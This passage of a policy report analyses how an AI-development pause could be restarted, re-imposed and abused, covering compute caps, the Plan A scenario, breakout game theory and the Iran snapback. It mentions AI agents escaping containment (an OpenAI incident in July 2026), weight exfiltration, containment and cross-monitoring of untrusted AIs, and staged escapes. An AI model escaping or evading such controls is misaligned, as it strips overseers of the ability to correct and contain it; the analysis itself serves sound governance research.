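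More checks also mean more chances of a mistaken refusal. A panel of three judges with the error rates used earlier wrongly refuses a safe step 10% of the time, so it has a 41% chance of refusing at least one of five safe steps. Such mistakes are tolerable if the developer can apply again with better evidence and loses months instead of years.

#### The capability ceiling

A capability ceiling can cover improvements made after training, which a compute cap misses. It might forbid any system that can complete a month-long AI research project without human help. The participating governments would raise the ceiling together so that no government gained from moving first.

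Developers find out whether a model is above the ceiling only after training it, so they need a rule for models that exceed it by accident. Such a model could stay in its monitored data centre, with its developer barred from using or selling it, while regulators lowered the cap to the last size that had passed. Companies would then know from the cap which runs were legal before starting them, and the ceiling would still apply to any model that turned out more capable than expected.

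#### Chip stocks before the restart

Both limits become harder to enforce if chips accumulate during the halt. In the schedule above, the first permitted run would use only about 3% of the compute that developers could otherwise put into a run of the same length, and inspectors would have to verify that the rest was idle or serving customers. The share would be even smaller after a longer halt. If a company's compute doubled every six months for five years, the share it needed to repeat its original rate of progress would fall from a half to 1/2,048, and an inspector could easily miss a company using twice that share.

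Limiting the stock of chips beforehand is easier. An agreement could slow chip production during the halt, or direct new production to inference-only chips. It could also license training-capable chips in batches and release one batch with each approved step. With fewer chips available, customers would face higher prices or use AI less, which is probably acceptable for a year or two but much harder to defend for ten.

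### Plan A

The fullest published example of a ramp-up is a scenario called Plan A. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported its release on 9 July. Plan A assumes that people cannot prevent superintelligence but can slow its development until the world is ready. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, decisive action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

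*Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by the blogger Scott Alexander, describes how the decade would go in a scenario he helped write. The two governments find about 98.5% of existing chips and move them into data centres that both can inspect. After an initial halt, training speeds up again in the early 2030s under a shared capability ceiling, which both countries raise together and at the same rate. Existing companies still train the models and sell access to them.

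In about 2035 the two countries stop development again, with models roughly as able as the best human experts. Huge numbers of copies then work on alignment. Because the plan doesn't assume these models are trustworthy, they stay in guarded data centres with connections so slow that copying out their weights would take decades, and AIs from other companies and countries monitor them. Alexander acknowledges that this containment would fail against a superintelligence, so the plan stops before building one.

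Around 2040, if the governments are very sure that the AIs are aligned, they give the AIs the final say over the most dangerous decisions, such as launching nuclear weapons, and leave everyday policy to people. Development of superintelligence then resumes. Alexander says that it resumes so soon only for the sake of the story, and that he would give the AIs until 2100 if they said they needed that long to be sure.

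#### Why not wait longer

Alexander gives four reasons for finishing within a decade or two:

- The agreement may collapse. The START treaties lasted a few decades, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.
- Some chips will stay hidden. If China concealed 1.5% of its compute, the AI Futures Project calculates that a secret programme would need somewhat more than a decade to reach a decisive advantage.
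- Chips and methods improve until a university-sized cluster can train a dangerous model, and then nobody can verify compliance.
- The background risks to civilisation continue during the wait.

Each of these reasons limits the time before 2040 much more than the time after it, because aligned AIs with control over the weapons could keep the agreement in force. The later restart can therefore be delayed only if governments have already handed some of their most important powers to AIs. If they refused, they would reach 2040 with an ageing agreement, and all of these reasons would still apply. In that case, Plan A is much less flexible than the remark about 2100 suggests.

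#### Plan S

The main alternative to Plan A is a complete halt, without Plan A's scaling in the early 2030s. The AI Futures Project calls this Plan S and is sympathetic to it. The group thinks Plan S is better if the agreement is stable and stronger models would add more danger than help, but Plan A is better if the agreement is likely to break down and those models would make safety research much faster. It thinks even a well-run Plan S could plausibly collapse within about a decade and start another race. In its view, the best versions of Plan S are explicitly temporary and use several years of the halt to work out how to resume development.

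The two plans are therefore closer than their names suggest, since both stop early and restart later. They differ in how capable the models are during the longest wait. Under Plan S, researchers have roughly the models they started with, and far fewer people and companies have a stake in the next step. Under Plan A, researchers have expert-level AI assistants and an enormous stock of chips. A hidden project would matter less under Plan A, because legitimate projects would have much more compute, but the collapse of the agreement would matter more.

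#### The dry tinder problem

Davidson compares Plan A to a city that stops a fire at its gates and then fills its streets with dry wood. Under the plan, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the agreement holds back the use of better methods. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate of how much compute speeds up research, an uncontrolled burst of AI-driven progress would be 25 times as fast in 2033 and about 600 times as fast in 2040. A burst that would originally have taken a year would take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Under Gan's weaker assumption, it would still be 100 times as fast in 2040 and take less than four days.

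Banned methods pile up too. Under Plan A, companies publish their research, and the governments then decide which methods are too dangerous to use. A country that broke the agreement could adopt all the banned methods at once.

How much this matters depends on the alternative. As Forethought notes, if an uncontrolled race is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster adds little risk. If the risk without Plan A is 10%, and a shortage of compute would have kept progress slow, the extra chips could create a new danger. The AI Futures Project relies on each country threatening to destroy the other's data centres after a violation. Davidson doubts that a government would do this, because it would lose its own too.

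Davidson would rather freeze hardware growth first and let capabilities rise slowly through better methods. His best argument is that this keeps options open. Governments could add chips later if they needed them, whereas governments that had already built thousands of data centres would be very reluctant to demolish them. He admits two serious drawbacks. More efficient models may reason in ways that people cannot read, while large models have the capacity to reason in plain language. Methods also leak to secret projects much more easily than chips do. He is unsure which approach is safer.

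Davidson's order seems better for a restart that governments may want to reverse, at least for the first few steps. But it would make the ramp-up depend on controlling methods, which is much harder for inspectors than counting chips. The schedule above avoids some of this difficulty by letting methods improve and adjusting the cap to match, though how well it works depends on how well regulators can measure the improvement.

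#### Who decides, and whether the ceiling would hold

*AI 2040* says much more about making compute visible than about how the two countries would use what they saw. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan has no decision procedures and so contains only half of a deal. This gap is serious because the plan relies on the countries raising a ceiling jointly. If the United States thought the models of 2032 were safe and China did not, the ceiling would presumably stay where it was, and either country could hold out for concessions, as under any rule that requires both to agree.

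Another objection is that the long stop in the mid-2030s could not work. A reader responding to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* argues that millions of expert-level AIs would produce superintelligence within a few years, well before 2040. The ceiling forbids this, so the objection is about whether it could be enforced. Expert-level AIs would be good at finding improvements. Some of these would look harmless, and inspectors would have to recognise them as quickly as the AIs found them.

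### Approval at every stage

Carlsmith prefers repeated checks, which resemble the scaling policies that AI companies have written for themselves. He thinks it is misleading to picture a single pause in which researchers make a lot of progress on alignment and after which the race resumes as before. Under repeated checks, the developer has to show only that the next stage is safe enough, and nobody has to declare the alignment problem solved. The judges can also take account of how things have changed. If unapproved projects were catching up, for instance, it might make sense to accept weaker evidence than before, since someone less careful would take the lead during a long wait.

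One long pause is simpler, and governments can agree to it more easily than to a series of standards. Carlsmith grants that a plain halt might be worth having if the danger were extreme and anything more elaborate proved too complicated at first. He objects mainly to having no plan for approvals, partly because he suspects that governments are less likely to adopt a regime that offers no way to resume development.

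Within one country, repeated approval resembles how governments already certify aircraft and medicines. A company shows the regulator its evidence, including trade secrets, and the regulator keeps the secrets from competitors. Carlsmith thinks this could work reasonably well for AI. But the United States and China have no regulator that both would trust. If an international body needed to see how an American company trained its model, American officials would assume that the methods would soon reach Beijing. Leaked methods would also help secret projects, which would shorten the time the restrictions could last. The schedule above requires five approvals in two years, and methods could leak during each one.

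Plan A removes the secrets by making all the research public. Carlsmith expects the leading country's security agencies to find that very hard to accept, because the country would give up its lead in methods even if the agreement later failed. Plan A would also reduce the country's lead in chips. In Davidson's figures, the American share of the world's compute falls from 80% before the deal to 35% in 2040, while China's rises from 8% to 20%.

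Early steps could avoid much of this problem if their safety depended on containment, which inspectors can test without learning how the developer trained the model. Inspectors would need to see much more once a developer asked to take a step that was safe only if the model had the right aims.

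## Stopping again after a restart or a violation

Restarting in small steps is safer than restarting all at once only if governments can stop when a step goes wrong. To do that, they need a trigger agreed on beforehand, a timely decision, uninterrupted monitoring, and restrictions that still work on the chips and models that exist by then. Nobody has reimposed an AI pause, so the evidence comes mainly from an economic model and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran.

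### A warning and a breakout

Governments might want to stop again because a lawfully trained model turns out to be more dangerous than its tests suggested. They would then restore the old limits for everyone, so no country would lose much ground to another. They will probably argue about whether the warning is serious, and a developer that has just paid for a large training run has a strong incentive to say it isn't. They may also have little time to act. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice that its agents had escaped in July 2026.

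A breakout occurs when a party returns to prohibited development, secretly or openly, while others still comply. The countries that obeyed the limits are still under them, so nothing needs to be reimposed on them. Those countries can press the violator to stop, or resume training to avoid falling behind, which ends the pause. The threat to resume may deter cheating, but carrying it out starts the race that the pause was meant to prevent.

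### How long a country has to respond

Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock*, published in November 2026, works out when that threat is enough. In its scenario, two countries pause with the follower six months behind the leader, and the follower then secretly resumes. The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, picking up methods the leader already has. Diffusion closes about 10.6% of the remaining gap each month, so it helps a lot at first and very little once the gap is nearly closed.

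In a simplified version with constant research speed, the follower catches up after

T = ln(1 + δG/a) / δ

months, where G is the gap, δ is the share that diffusion closes each month and a is the speed of the follower's own research. If diffusion initially contributes about four times as much as the follower's own research, T is twice the original lead. The leader in Gan's example therefore has 12 months before the follower overtakes it, although it was only six months ahead.

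The response window is normally the time between detecting a breakout and the point when it is too late to respond. Gan measures the window from when the cheating begins, so his includes the time needed to detect it. The leader keeps its lead only if detecting the breakout and restarting together take less time than the cheater needs to catch up.

The catch-up time shrinks even while both countries obey the pause, because research capacity keeps doubling every 12 months. A follower that starts cheating after a year of compliance has the same gap to close as one that cheats from the first day, but it has more chips, so it needs only 8.6 months. Inspectors who take up to ten months to find a secret project would therefore find it in time at the start of the pause, but might not a year later.

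### What monitoring costs

To find out whether governments would comply, Gan gives each outcome a value. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause, 1.0 if both race, 3.2 if it cheats and the other responds too late, and 0.6 if it keeps waiting while the other cheats. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, the other country restarts and both get 1.0. With a probability q of getting caught in time, cheating doesn't pay if

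3.2 × (1 − q) + 1.0 × q ≤ 2.5

which is true when q is at least 32%. Inspectors make findings at random, at an average rate of m a month, so the chance of catching a cheater within a window of w months is 1 − e^(−mw). For that to reach 32%, mw has to be 0.383. With a 12-month window, m is 0.032, or one finding every 31 months on average.

Monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × m. Neither will accept a loss of more than 1.5, the difference in payoff between pausing and racing, so m can be at most 0.056. The window must therefore be at least 0.383/0.056, or 6.89 months, and the catch-up time falls to that level after 18.9 months.

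| Months into the pause | Catch-up time | Findings needed per month | Value of pausing after monitoring costs | Better than racing (1.0)? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 months | 0.032 | 1.64 | Yes |
| 6 | 10.25 months | 0.037 | 1.49 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.61 months | 0.045 | 1.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.10 months | 0.054 | 1.04 | Barely |
| 24 | 5.74 months | 0.067 | 0.70 | No |

Inspectors could still deter cheating after two years, but both countries would rather race than pay for it. The date when this happens depends heavily on the details:

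| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation holds |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries verifiably do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | It never begins |
| Restarting takes one month | 14.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | It never begins |

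Matched safety research helps because it makes the pause safer, so both countries would lose more by ending it. Halving the cost of monitoring might help even more than the table suggests. In the example of a 36-month pause, after month 31.8 a cheater could no longer catch up before the scheduled restart.

Slow restarts greatly weaken deterrence. A country that needed eight months to resume AI training, about as long as the United States took to resume atmospheric nuclear testing after the Soviet Union did in 1961, would need a catch-up time of 14.9 months, but in the example it is only 12 months on the first day. To deter cheating, a government has to keep some ability to restart quickly, but that ability also makes it easier for the government itself to cheat.

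### What this implies for a five-year pause

The months in these tables are not forecasts. Gan chose the values of the outcomes and the cost of monitoring without evidence, and the six-month lead and 12-month catch-up time are the AI Futures Project's judgements. Gan also holds the leader's own opportunity to cheat fixed at 12 months and assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm.

In the model, being overtaken also counts as a decisive loss. In the same scenario, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the waiting leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the final capability level first, in month 39.6. Cheating therefore matters less if the important thing is who finishes first than if a temporary lead is enough to do serious harm, for example through cyberattacks.

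Even when cooperation "holds", the pause is not secure, because a 32% chance of getting caught is enough to make cheating unattractive on average. A government that cheated anyway would have a 68% chance of getting away with it. If both countries spent the most they were willing to on monitoring, a cheater would still succeed about half the time at the beginning of the pause. Reducing that chance to 10% would cost each country 5.2, more than three times what the pause is worth to it.

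The threat to restart may not be believable either. Gan's example assumes a 40% chance of catastrophe if both countries race. If that chance were 80%, as in Gan's development scenario, the leader would rather fall behind than race, so the threat would not deter the follower. Safety research makes the threat believable after 6.1 months, and cooperation then holds only until month 10.4.

In the model, cooperation ends before a five-year pause like the one in Plan A is over. Continuing the model's equations gives a catch-up time of about 3.5 months at the three-year mark and two months at the four-year mark. Even if monitoring costs half as much and both countries do the same safety research, cooperation ends around month 42.

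Slower growth in the stock of chips would help more. In this model, the window stops shrinking if that stock stops growing. Epoch AI estimates that the world's compute is already growing more slowly than Gan assumes. But he leaves out improvements in methods during the pause, which would shorten the window even if chip production stopped. A five-year pause therefore probably needs limits on both chip production and research, with detection deadlines that become shorter each year.

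It is unclear whether inspectors could meet such deadlines. *How to Catch a GPU* finds that 15.7 million of the 20.2 million AI chips produced can be traced to the company that owns them. Many of the others are probably traceable too, but about a million could remain unaccounted for. That is about 5% of the total, far more than the 0.1% in Krueger's estimate, and ten times the 100,000 chips Fithian thinks OpenAI needed for Astra. Hiding 100,000 chips in one place would still be difficult. Inspectors could look for heat in infrared satellite images and for purchases of specialised equipment, although *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that they would struggle to find underwater data centres and others with very good security this way.

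### Setting the limit by breakout time

The Iran deal aimed to keep Iran at least a year away from having a nuclear bomb, so other governments would have time to react if it tried to build one. A proposal from September 2026 applies this idea to AI. Regulators would estimate how long a skilled and well-funded team would need to get from permitted models to gravely dangerous ones, such as models that could improve themselves without human help or enable biological weapons attacks. They would then set the limits so that this breakout time was at least two or three years.

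The margin is large because the estimate could easily be wrong. If regulators aim for a breakout time of three years and the true figure is one, they still have time to act, but they may not if they aim for one year and it is really four months. Regulators could lengthen the breakout time by permitting only weaker models or allowing each company fewer chips, and they would tighten one of these limits if someone published a more efficient training method.

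Setting a limit by breakout time is better than asking only whether today's models are dangerous, because a harmless model can still be a short step from a dangerous one. But estimating a breakout time for AI means forecasting research that nobody has done, whereas nuclear inspectors can weigh uranium. The proposal estimates that fully self-improving AI is only one or two years away at the current pace, so regulators would have to undo some existing progress to reach their target. It suggests destroying the weights of some of the strongest existing models, but this would not remove openly published models, which it estimates are six to eight months behind.

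The limits would also need constant tightening. If research capacity doubles every 12 months, as in Gan's model, a breakout time of 36 months at the beginning of a pause becomes T months after d months, where

2^(T/12) = 1 + 7 × 2^(−d/12)

The 7 is 2³ − 1, the growth in capacity over three years. The breakout time falls to 26 months after one year, 17.5 after two and 11 after three, which is below the one-year minimum even if nobody has cheated or invented anything.

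### The snapback in the Iran deal

A snapback is a rule that brings suspended restrictions back without a new agreement. When Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme in 2015, the UN Security Council lifted its sanctions in Resolution 2231. Reimposing them would normally have required another resolution, which any of the five permanent members could veto. Sievers and Daws (2015), in *Will the Iran Plan of Action “snapback” provision have a wider impact*, explain how the Council reversed the question:

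1. A country in the deal notifies the Council of what it believes is "significant non-performance".
2. If no member proposes a resolution to keep the sanctions lifted within ten days, the Council's president does so.
3. The Council votes within 30 days of the notification.
4. If the resolution fails, the old sanctions return at midnight after the thirtieth day.

A veto could therefore only help bring the sanctions back. John Bolton, a former US ambassador to the UN, complained that others could use this precedent to get around an American veto. Sievers and Daws reply that the Council can create such a rule only if no permanent member vetoes it. An AI agreement could work the same way, with the United States and China each consenting to the snapback once, when they sign.

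The rule should also state who may use it. The United States left the Iran deal in 2018 but tried to trigger its snapback on 20 August 2020, as Völkerrechtsblog's *Note on The United States' Claim to Activate the Snapback Mechanism* (2020) records. Other countries disputed that the United States still counted as a participant, and the sanctions stayed lifted.

France, Germany and Britain successfully triggered the snapback mechanism on 28 August 2025, in a letter listed in United Nations (2025). On 19 September, only four of the Security Council's 15 members voted to keep the sanctions on Iran lifted, according to the United Nations' *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution that Would Continue Iran Sanctions Relief*. A week later, Russia and China proposed a six-month delay and lost by the same margin (United Nations, *Security Council Fails to Adopt Resolution Extending Joint Comprehensive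 Plan of Action*, 2025). The sanctions returned on schedule on 27 September, three weeks before Resolution 2231 was due to expire.

Deciding to use the rule took much longer. France said Iran had stopped keeping its commitments in 2019, and the three European countries started the deal's dispute procedure in January 2020. They then waited more than five and a half years before starting the rule's 30-day process. In Gan's example, even the 30 days would matter, because each month of delay ends cooperation about four months sooner.

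#### What happened after the sanctions returned

Russia's representative told the Council that "there has been no snapback and there will be no snapback". Although Russia and China could not prevent the sanctions from returning, they could block the appointment of people to enforce them. The sanctions committee still had no chair in September 2026 (The National's *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee* (2026)). The Council never approved the members of the committee's expert panel, and on 17 September Russia and China vetoed an extension of the panel's mandate (The Siasat Daily's *Russia, China veto UN bid to monitor Iran sanctions* (2026)). A year earlier, the analyst Behnam Ben Taleblu had told RFE/RL (2025) that he would judge the snapback by whether governments could recreate this panel, and by that standard it has failed.

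Inspectors also lost access. In September 2025 Iran and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, agreed on procedures for inspecting all of Iran's nuclear sites. Iran declared the agreement void on 20 November, according to the agency's report, printed in Tabnak's *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026). A year later Western governments were still asking Iran to let inspectors return to the sites that Israel and the United States had bombed in June 2025 (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Inspectors had also not seen a uranium-enrichment plant that Iran had declared at Isfahan, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). The snapback was not the only cause, since the bombing came first and Iran had passed a law in July 2025 suspending cooperation.

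The returned sanctions are also hard to lift. When the United States and Iran negotiated in June 2026, any relief from UN sanctions still had to go through a divided Security Council, according to Arab News' *UN sanctions loom over US-Iran peace deal* (2026). The rule let governments bring sanctions back automatically but gave them no automatic way to end them. In an AI agreement, countries would then have a strong reason to resist any use of the snapback, since they could expect a reimposed pause to last indefinitely. Each reimposed pause should therefore have its own restart date. The snapback should also automatically restore the inspectors' budget and powers along with the limits.

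### When governments can no longer stop

A snapback is useless if the restrictions it reimposes no longer work. Peter Barnett's *The Closing Window*, from August 2026, lists 15 developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI. It classes four as reversible, including refusals to allow inspections and the growing influence of AI companies. It classes another six as difficult to reverse, including society's dependence on AI and methods for training one model across many small sites.

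The other five are almost impossible to reverse:

- continued improvement in training methods
- new approaches that need much less compute, or that make models dangerous by running them for longer
- the creation of a catastrophically dangerous model
- the release of such a model
- the release of AI that can keep itself running without people

Creating a dangerous model is on the list even if its developer never releases it, because it is hard to prove that every copy is gone. The weights of the largest open models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. A later pause would therefore have to cover inference too, even on quite small groups of chips.

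Barnett warns that there may be no visible point of no return, so he recommends acting before the evidence is clear. His measures include tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated in a few places and requiring companies to report what their models can do. These measures are useful whether or not a pause happens, and they impose little burden compared with a pause.

However, his definition of a dangerous model is hard to combine with a restart. It includes any model that could substantially help to develop a catastrophic one, which arguably covers some existing models and would rule out most steps in a ramp-up. Before approving each step, judges could instead ask only whether everyone could still stop if the model proved dangerous. Regulators could partly test this with a drill in which developers halt every large run within a day and inspectors check that the chip register is still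 accurate. A country that failed would not be allowed to take its next step.

### A procedure for stopping again

The procedure below uses different first steps for the two cases. Nobody has adopted these terms, and the deadlines are illustrative.

| | Safety warning after a restart | Suspected breakout |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model escapes, fails a containment test or exceeds the capability ceiling | Chips are missing, a country refuses an inspection or inspectors find an undeclared data centre |
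| Automatic first step | Within 24 hours, all developers stop runs above the previous compute cap | Within 72 hours, inspectors get access to the site and chip deliveries to the country stop |
| Decision | A technical panel decides within 14 days whether to keep the lower cap | The other governments decide within 30 days whether the breakout is real |
| If they cannot agree | The lower cap stays for six months, then ends unless they extend it | Chip deliveries stay suspended until inspectors have finished their work |
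| If they confirm the problem | The pause continues until a new safety case passes | The violator must stop, and the others may take one step of the ramp-up if it refuses |

A safety warning triggers an automatic halt, which developers can undo in a day. The first step after a suspected breakout is an inspection, because if the other countries restarted automatically, a false alarm could start a real race, which would be much harder to undo.

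Gan's values give a rough idea of how sure a government should be that the breakout is real before it restarts. If the chance that it is real is q, waiting is worth 0.6 × q + 2.5 × (1 − q). Restarting is worth 1.0 whether or not the breakout is real, assuming the other country would respond to a mistaken restart by restarting too. Restarting is better only if q is above 79%.

A single alarm will rarely be that convincing. Suppose that a serious problem exists in one month out of 100, and that the monitoring system detects it 90% of the time but also raises a false alarm in 5% of normal months. Only 15% of its alarms would be real. If a second, independent check with the same error rates also finds a problem, the chance that the problem is real rises to 77%, just below the level that would justify restarting the pause.

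For a two-week halt, it may be enough that 15% of alarms are real. There would be about 5.5 false alarms for every real one, so developers would lose 11 weeks of training to false alarms for each real problem the system caught. That loss is reasonable if the problem is a model trying to escape, but too large for a minor fault, so the agreement should reserve the automatic halt for a short list of serious events. It should also require a record of how each alarm turned out, because developers may respond more slowly after several false alarms, and regulators will need evidence to decide whether to adjust the monitors or drop a trigger.

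Waiting for the second check before halting would avoid nearly all the unnecessary stops, but a real problem would continue in the meantime. It would also go uncorrected more often, because both checks would have to detect it, and both do so 81% of the time.

When a breakout is suspected, the inspection is the second check, and its deadline must fall within the response window. In Gan's example, the window after two years is 5.74 months. If the inspection and the decision together take 33 days, about four and a half months remain to notice the breakout and restart. A country could use up much of that time by refusing access, so a refusal should count as evidence against it. But governments also refuse inspections to protect military secrets, so they should agree before the pause begins on how inspectors will check sites that hold them.

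## Preventing abuse of the power to pause and restart

A regulator may refuse a restart out of caution or to protect a favoured company, and a developer may ask for one because it has good evidence or because its investors are impatient. Outsiders often can't tell which, so safeguards against abuse have to work without anyone proving a motive. Nobody has yet held the power to pause AI across the industry, so the evidence on how people might misuse it comes from emergency powers, temporary laws, and a 2026 dispute over why AI companies were asking for limits on themselves.

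### Leading companies that freeze their rivals in place

A pause can be profitable for the leading company. Suppose a company takes in $40 billion a year, spends $15 billion on serving customers and $30 billion on developing new models, and so loses $5 billion. If a pause lets it cut development spending to $10 billion while sales continue, it makes a profit of $15 billion. A competitor with few customers may not survive, because its investors were funding a chance to overtake the leader. According to *'개발 속도 조절' 주장하지만 속셈은 복잡한 美 AI기업들* (정, 2026), real AI companies have the same incentive, and the savings matter most to a company about to sell shares.

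How much the leader gains depends on the compute cap. If the cap allows models as strong as the leader's, followers can catch up during the pause. If the cap is far below the frontier, as in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, nobody can train a competitor to the models already on sale. A cap this low gives the widest safety margin, but it also protects the leader most.

David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science advisers, has accused Anthropic and OpenAI of wanting such protection. The Tribune's *Frontier AI slowdown debate intensifies as David Sacks urges voluntary action* reports that, in reply to Amodei's September essay, he said the two companies could slow down without anyone's permission because they set the frontier. If they refused, he wrote, their campaign was a bid for regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain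 it. He repeated the charge after the November essay, arguing that large laboratories can absorb the fixed costs of Amodei's plan but the makers of small custom models cannot, according to *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* reports that Vice President Vance called the companies' requests "a bit of a Trojan horse".

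Some of the evidence since then favours the companies. In September TechRadar pointed out that none of them had named a model it would delay. By the end of November Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, according to Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera*. Amodei also wants the law to apply only to frontier companies. The framework Anthropic published in June covers developers that train with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). DeepSeek-R1, trained with about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, would have been exempt. But the thresholds would cover any newcomer rich enough to threaten the leaders, so they address Sacks's point about small firms better than they address the suspicion that the leaders want to protect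 their position.

Sacks also accused the companies of seeking an approval process that would replace product liability. Amodei has since written that complying with AI legislation should not shield a company from lawsuits, which Mowshowitz strongly supports. The journalist Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Anthropic's leaders "aren't faking it". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine, but points out that his company is winning the race and preparing to sell shares. An honest executive can still believe that the safest arrangement is for their own company to stay ahead, so their sincerity does not settle whether a rule is fair.

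A better warning sign is a leader that supports a halt but opposes every term that would end its lead. Regulators could let any developer that passes the same tests train a model as strong as those already in public use, although more organisations would then hold powerful models that someone could steal. They could also tax revenue from frontier models during the pause and spend the money on safety research. In the example above, a levy of $20 billion would remove the leader's entire gain.

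### Governments that exempt themselves or extend their powers

A government that stops companies from training models may continue to train its own. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom warns that a national-security exemption would push AI work into the military sector, where he expects more emphasis on destructive uses, weaker democratic oversight and perhaps less competent alignment research. The exemption could also make it easier for officials to use AI to seize power. Even a small exemption could allow a large training run. If OpenAI needed 100,000 chips to train Astra, as Fithian estimates, exempting half a percent of the world's 20 million AI chips would be enough for another model of that size.

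Early signs that a government is exempting its own projects from the pause would include researchers leaving paused companies for defence contractors, and registered chips moving to sites that inspectors may not enter. The obvious safeguard is to apply the compute cap to state projects too. Armed forces could run approved models but not train stronger ones. Inspectors could count the chips at military sites and restrict the connections between them without reading what they compute. A rival country would probably insist on this in an international agreement. Bostrom thinks a well-verified international ban could avoid some of the danger of militarisation. A national pause has no foreign inspectors, so a government could exempt itself much more easily.

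Officials could also use their new powers for other purposes. A regulator that issues chip licences might refuse one to a company whose owners fund the opposition, or demand that a developer stop its model from answering questions about a scandal. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) that Amodei's long discussion of aligning AI never addresses how to align the officials who could shut it off.

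Carlsmith is less worried about domestic regulators, because they can pause and restart development without controlling any AI themselves. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aircraft without building them, and there are still several manufacturers. He worries more about a pause that merges all development into one project or relies on one country's military dominance to enforce it. He also finds the surveillance needed to rule out secret research everywhere frightening in itself. Bostrom lists a shift towards totalitarianism among the possible results of enforcing a pause. But unrestrained development can also concentrate power in a company or a government, and Carlsmith notes that a pause could give people time to build checks against that. He does not claim to know which effect is larger.

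The body that approves models should not own or operate any. The law should list the grounds on which that body may refuse a licence, so that a refusal for any other reason is plainly unlawful.

### A rival state that uses the halt to catch up

A country that is behind can gain from a pause without breaking any rule. It can buy chips, train models up to the cap and study the leader's safety cases for clues about methods. It can also keep objecting to a restart until it has caught up. Carlsmith says a halt could in principle freeze every country in place, but he expects that in many real versions democratic countries would lose some or all of their lead. He thinks AI safety advocates have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off, which matters because an authoritarian state could use AI to gain lasting dominance.

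The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes a model of an AI race by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of its four outcomes, called Subversion, the leader pauses while the follower sprints. In the model, this ends when the follower comes to see a catastrophe as worse, rather than when it has fewer chips. Sharing evidence about dangerous incidents might therefore do more than export controls to make a rival willing to stop. Access to chips would still affect how quickly an unwilling rival could catch up.

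China makes the opposite accusation, as in the Global Times article that Romero quotes. Either side could be right, depending on the terms. Limits that freeze each country's stock of chips protect the leader, while an equal cap on every training run lets the follower close the gap. Negotiators could reduce both fears by fixing the terms for the whole pause in advance and giving foreign judges access only to evidence about safety. It would be a warning sign if a country asked for technical details unrelated to its stated objections, or raised a new objection whenever someone answered the last one.

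A rival might also stage an incident. Its agents could break into a foreign data centre and release a model, or direct an AI system to attack a hospital and make it look as if the system had escaped. Under the illustrative procedure in the last section, anyone who staged an incident and persuaded enough panel members to block an agreement would gain half a year.

Investigators should be more suspicious of an incident if it happens just before a restart decision and the country that benefits refuses to hand over its records. Developers could send each log entry to an independent archive as it is written, so that nobody could alter it later, and investigators separate from the panel could establish the cause. Even a staged escape may reveal a real weakness, because a model that an intruder can release is not secure. The halt should therefore last until the developer has fixed the weakness.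 A country that staged the incident should lose its right to block the next restart.

### Opponents of AI who keep moving the bar

Some supporters of a pause don't want it to end, and others would lose from a restart because AI threatens their jobs or businesses. If they influence the restart condition, they can add a new requirement each time developers meet the old one, or demand proof that nobody could provide.

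A halt can last indefinitely without such a plan. Germany shut its oldest nuclear reactors for three months in March 2011, after the Fukushima accident in Japan. They never restarted, and the last German reactor closed in April 2023. Germany had decided years before the accident to phase out nuclear power, so the halt revived an existing policy. With AI, overhang is a further reason to delay, because the longer a pause lasts, the more frightening a restart looks.

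Bostrom compares endless postponement to a swimmer who decides to go in but balks at the cold water each time. Suppose officials review a pause every year and have an 80% chance of postponing the restart at each review. The average pause then lasts until the fifth review, and 11% of pauses continue past the tenth. If the chance of postponement is 90%, the average pause lasts until the tenth review, and 35% continue past it. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model can be used to help develop its successors has a similar weakness. Diario TI reports that a qualified agency could extend the wait. Unless the law limits the number of extensions, the agency could turn a short wait into a ban.

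*Misaligned Incentives in Pause Scenarios*, a 2026 LessWrong post, records a conversation with antra, a contributor at the research group Anima Labs. Antra thinks that politics would make lifting a pause "virtually impossible", and that participants would foresee this and prepare to defect. Antra expects people threatened by economic change to join the campaign for a pause, skilled lobbyists to pursue whatever pays best, and political operators to rewrite careful plans at the decisive moment. One reader replies that people would want to restart once they had good reason to trust the AIs. Bostrom thinks competition would probably prevent endless delay, but is less confident of this if an international body had broad discretion. Of the six moratoria described earlier, only the one on whaling is still in force, which suggests that a pause may become permanent but is far from certain to.

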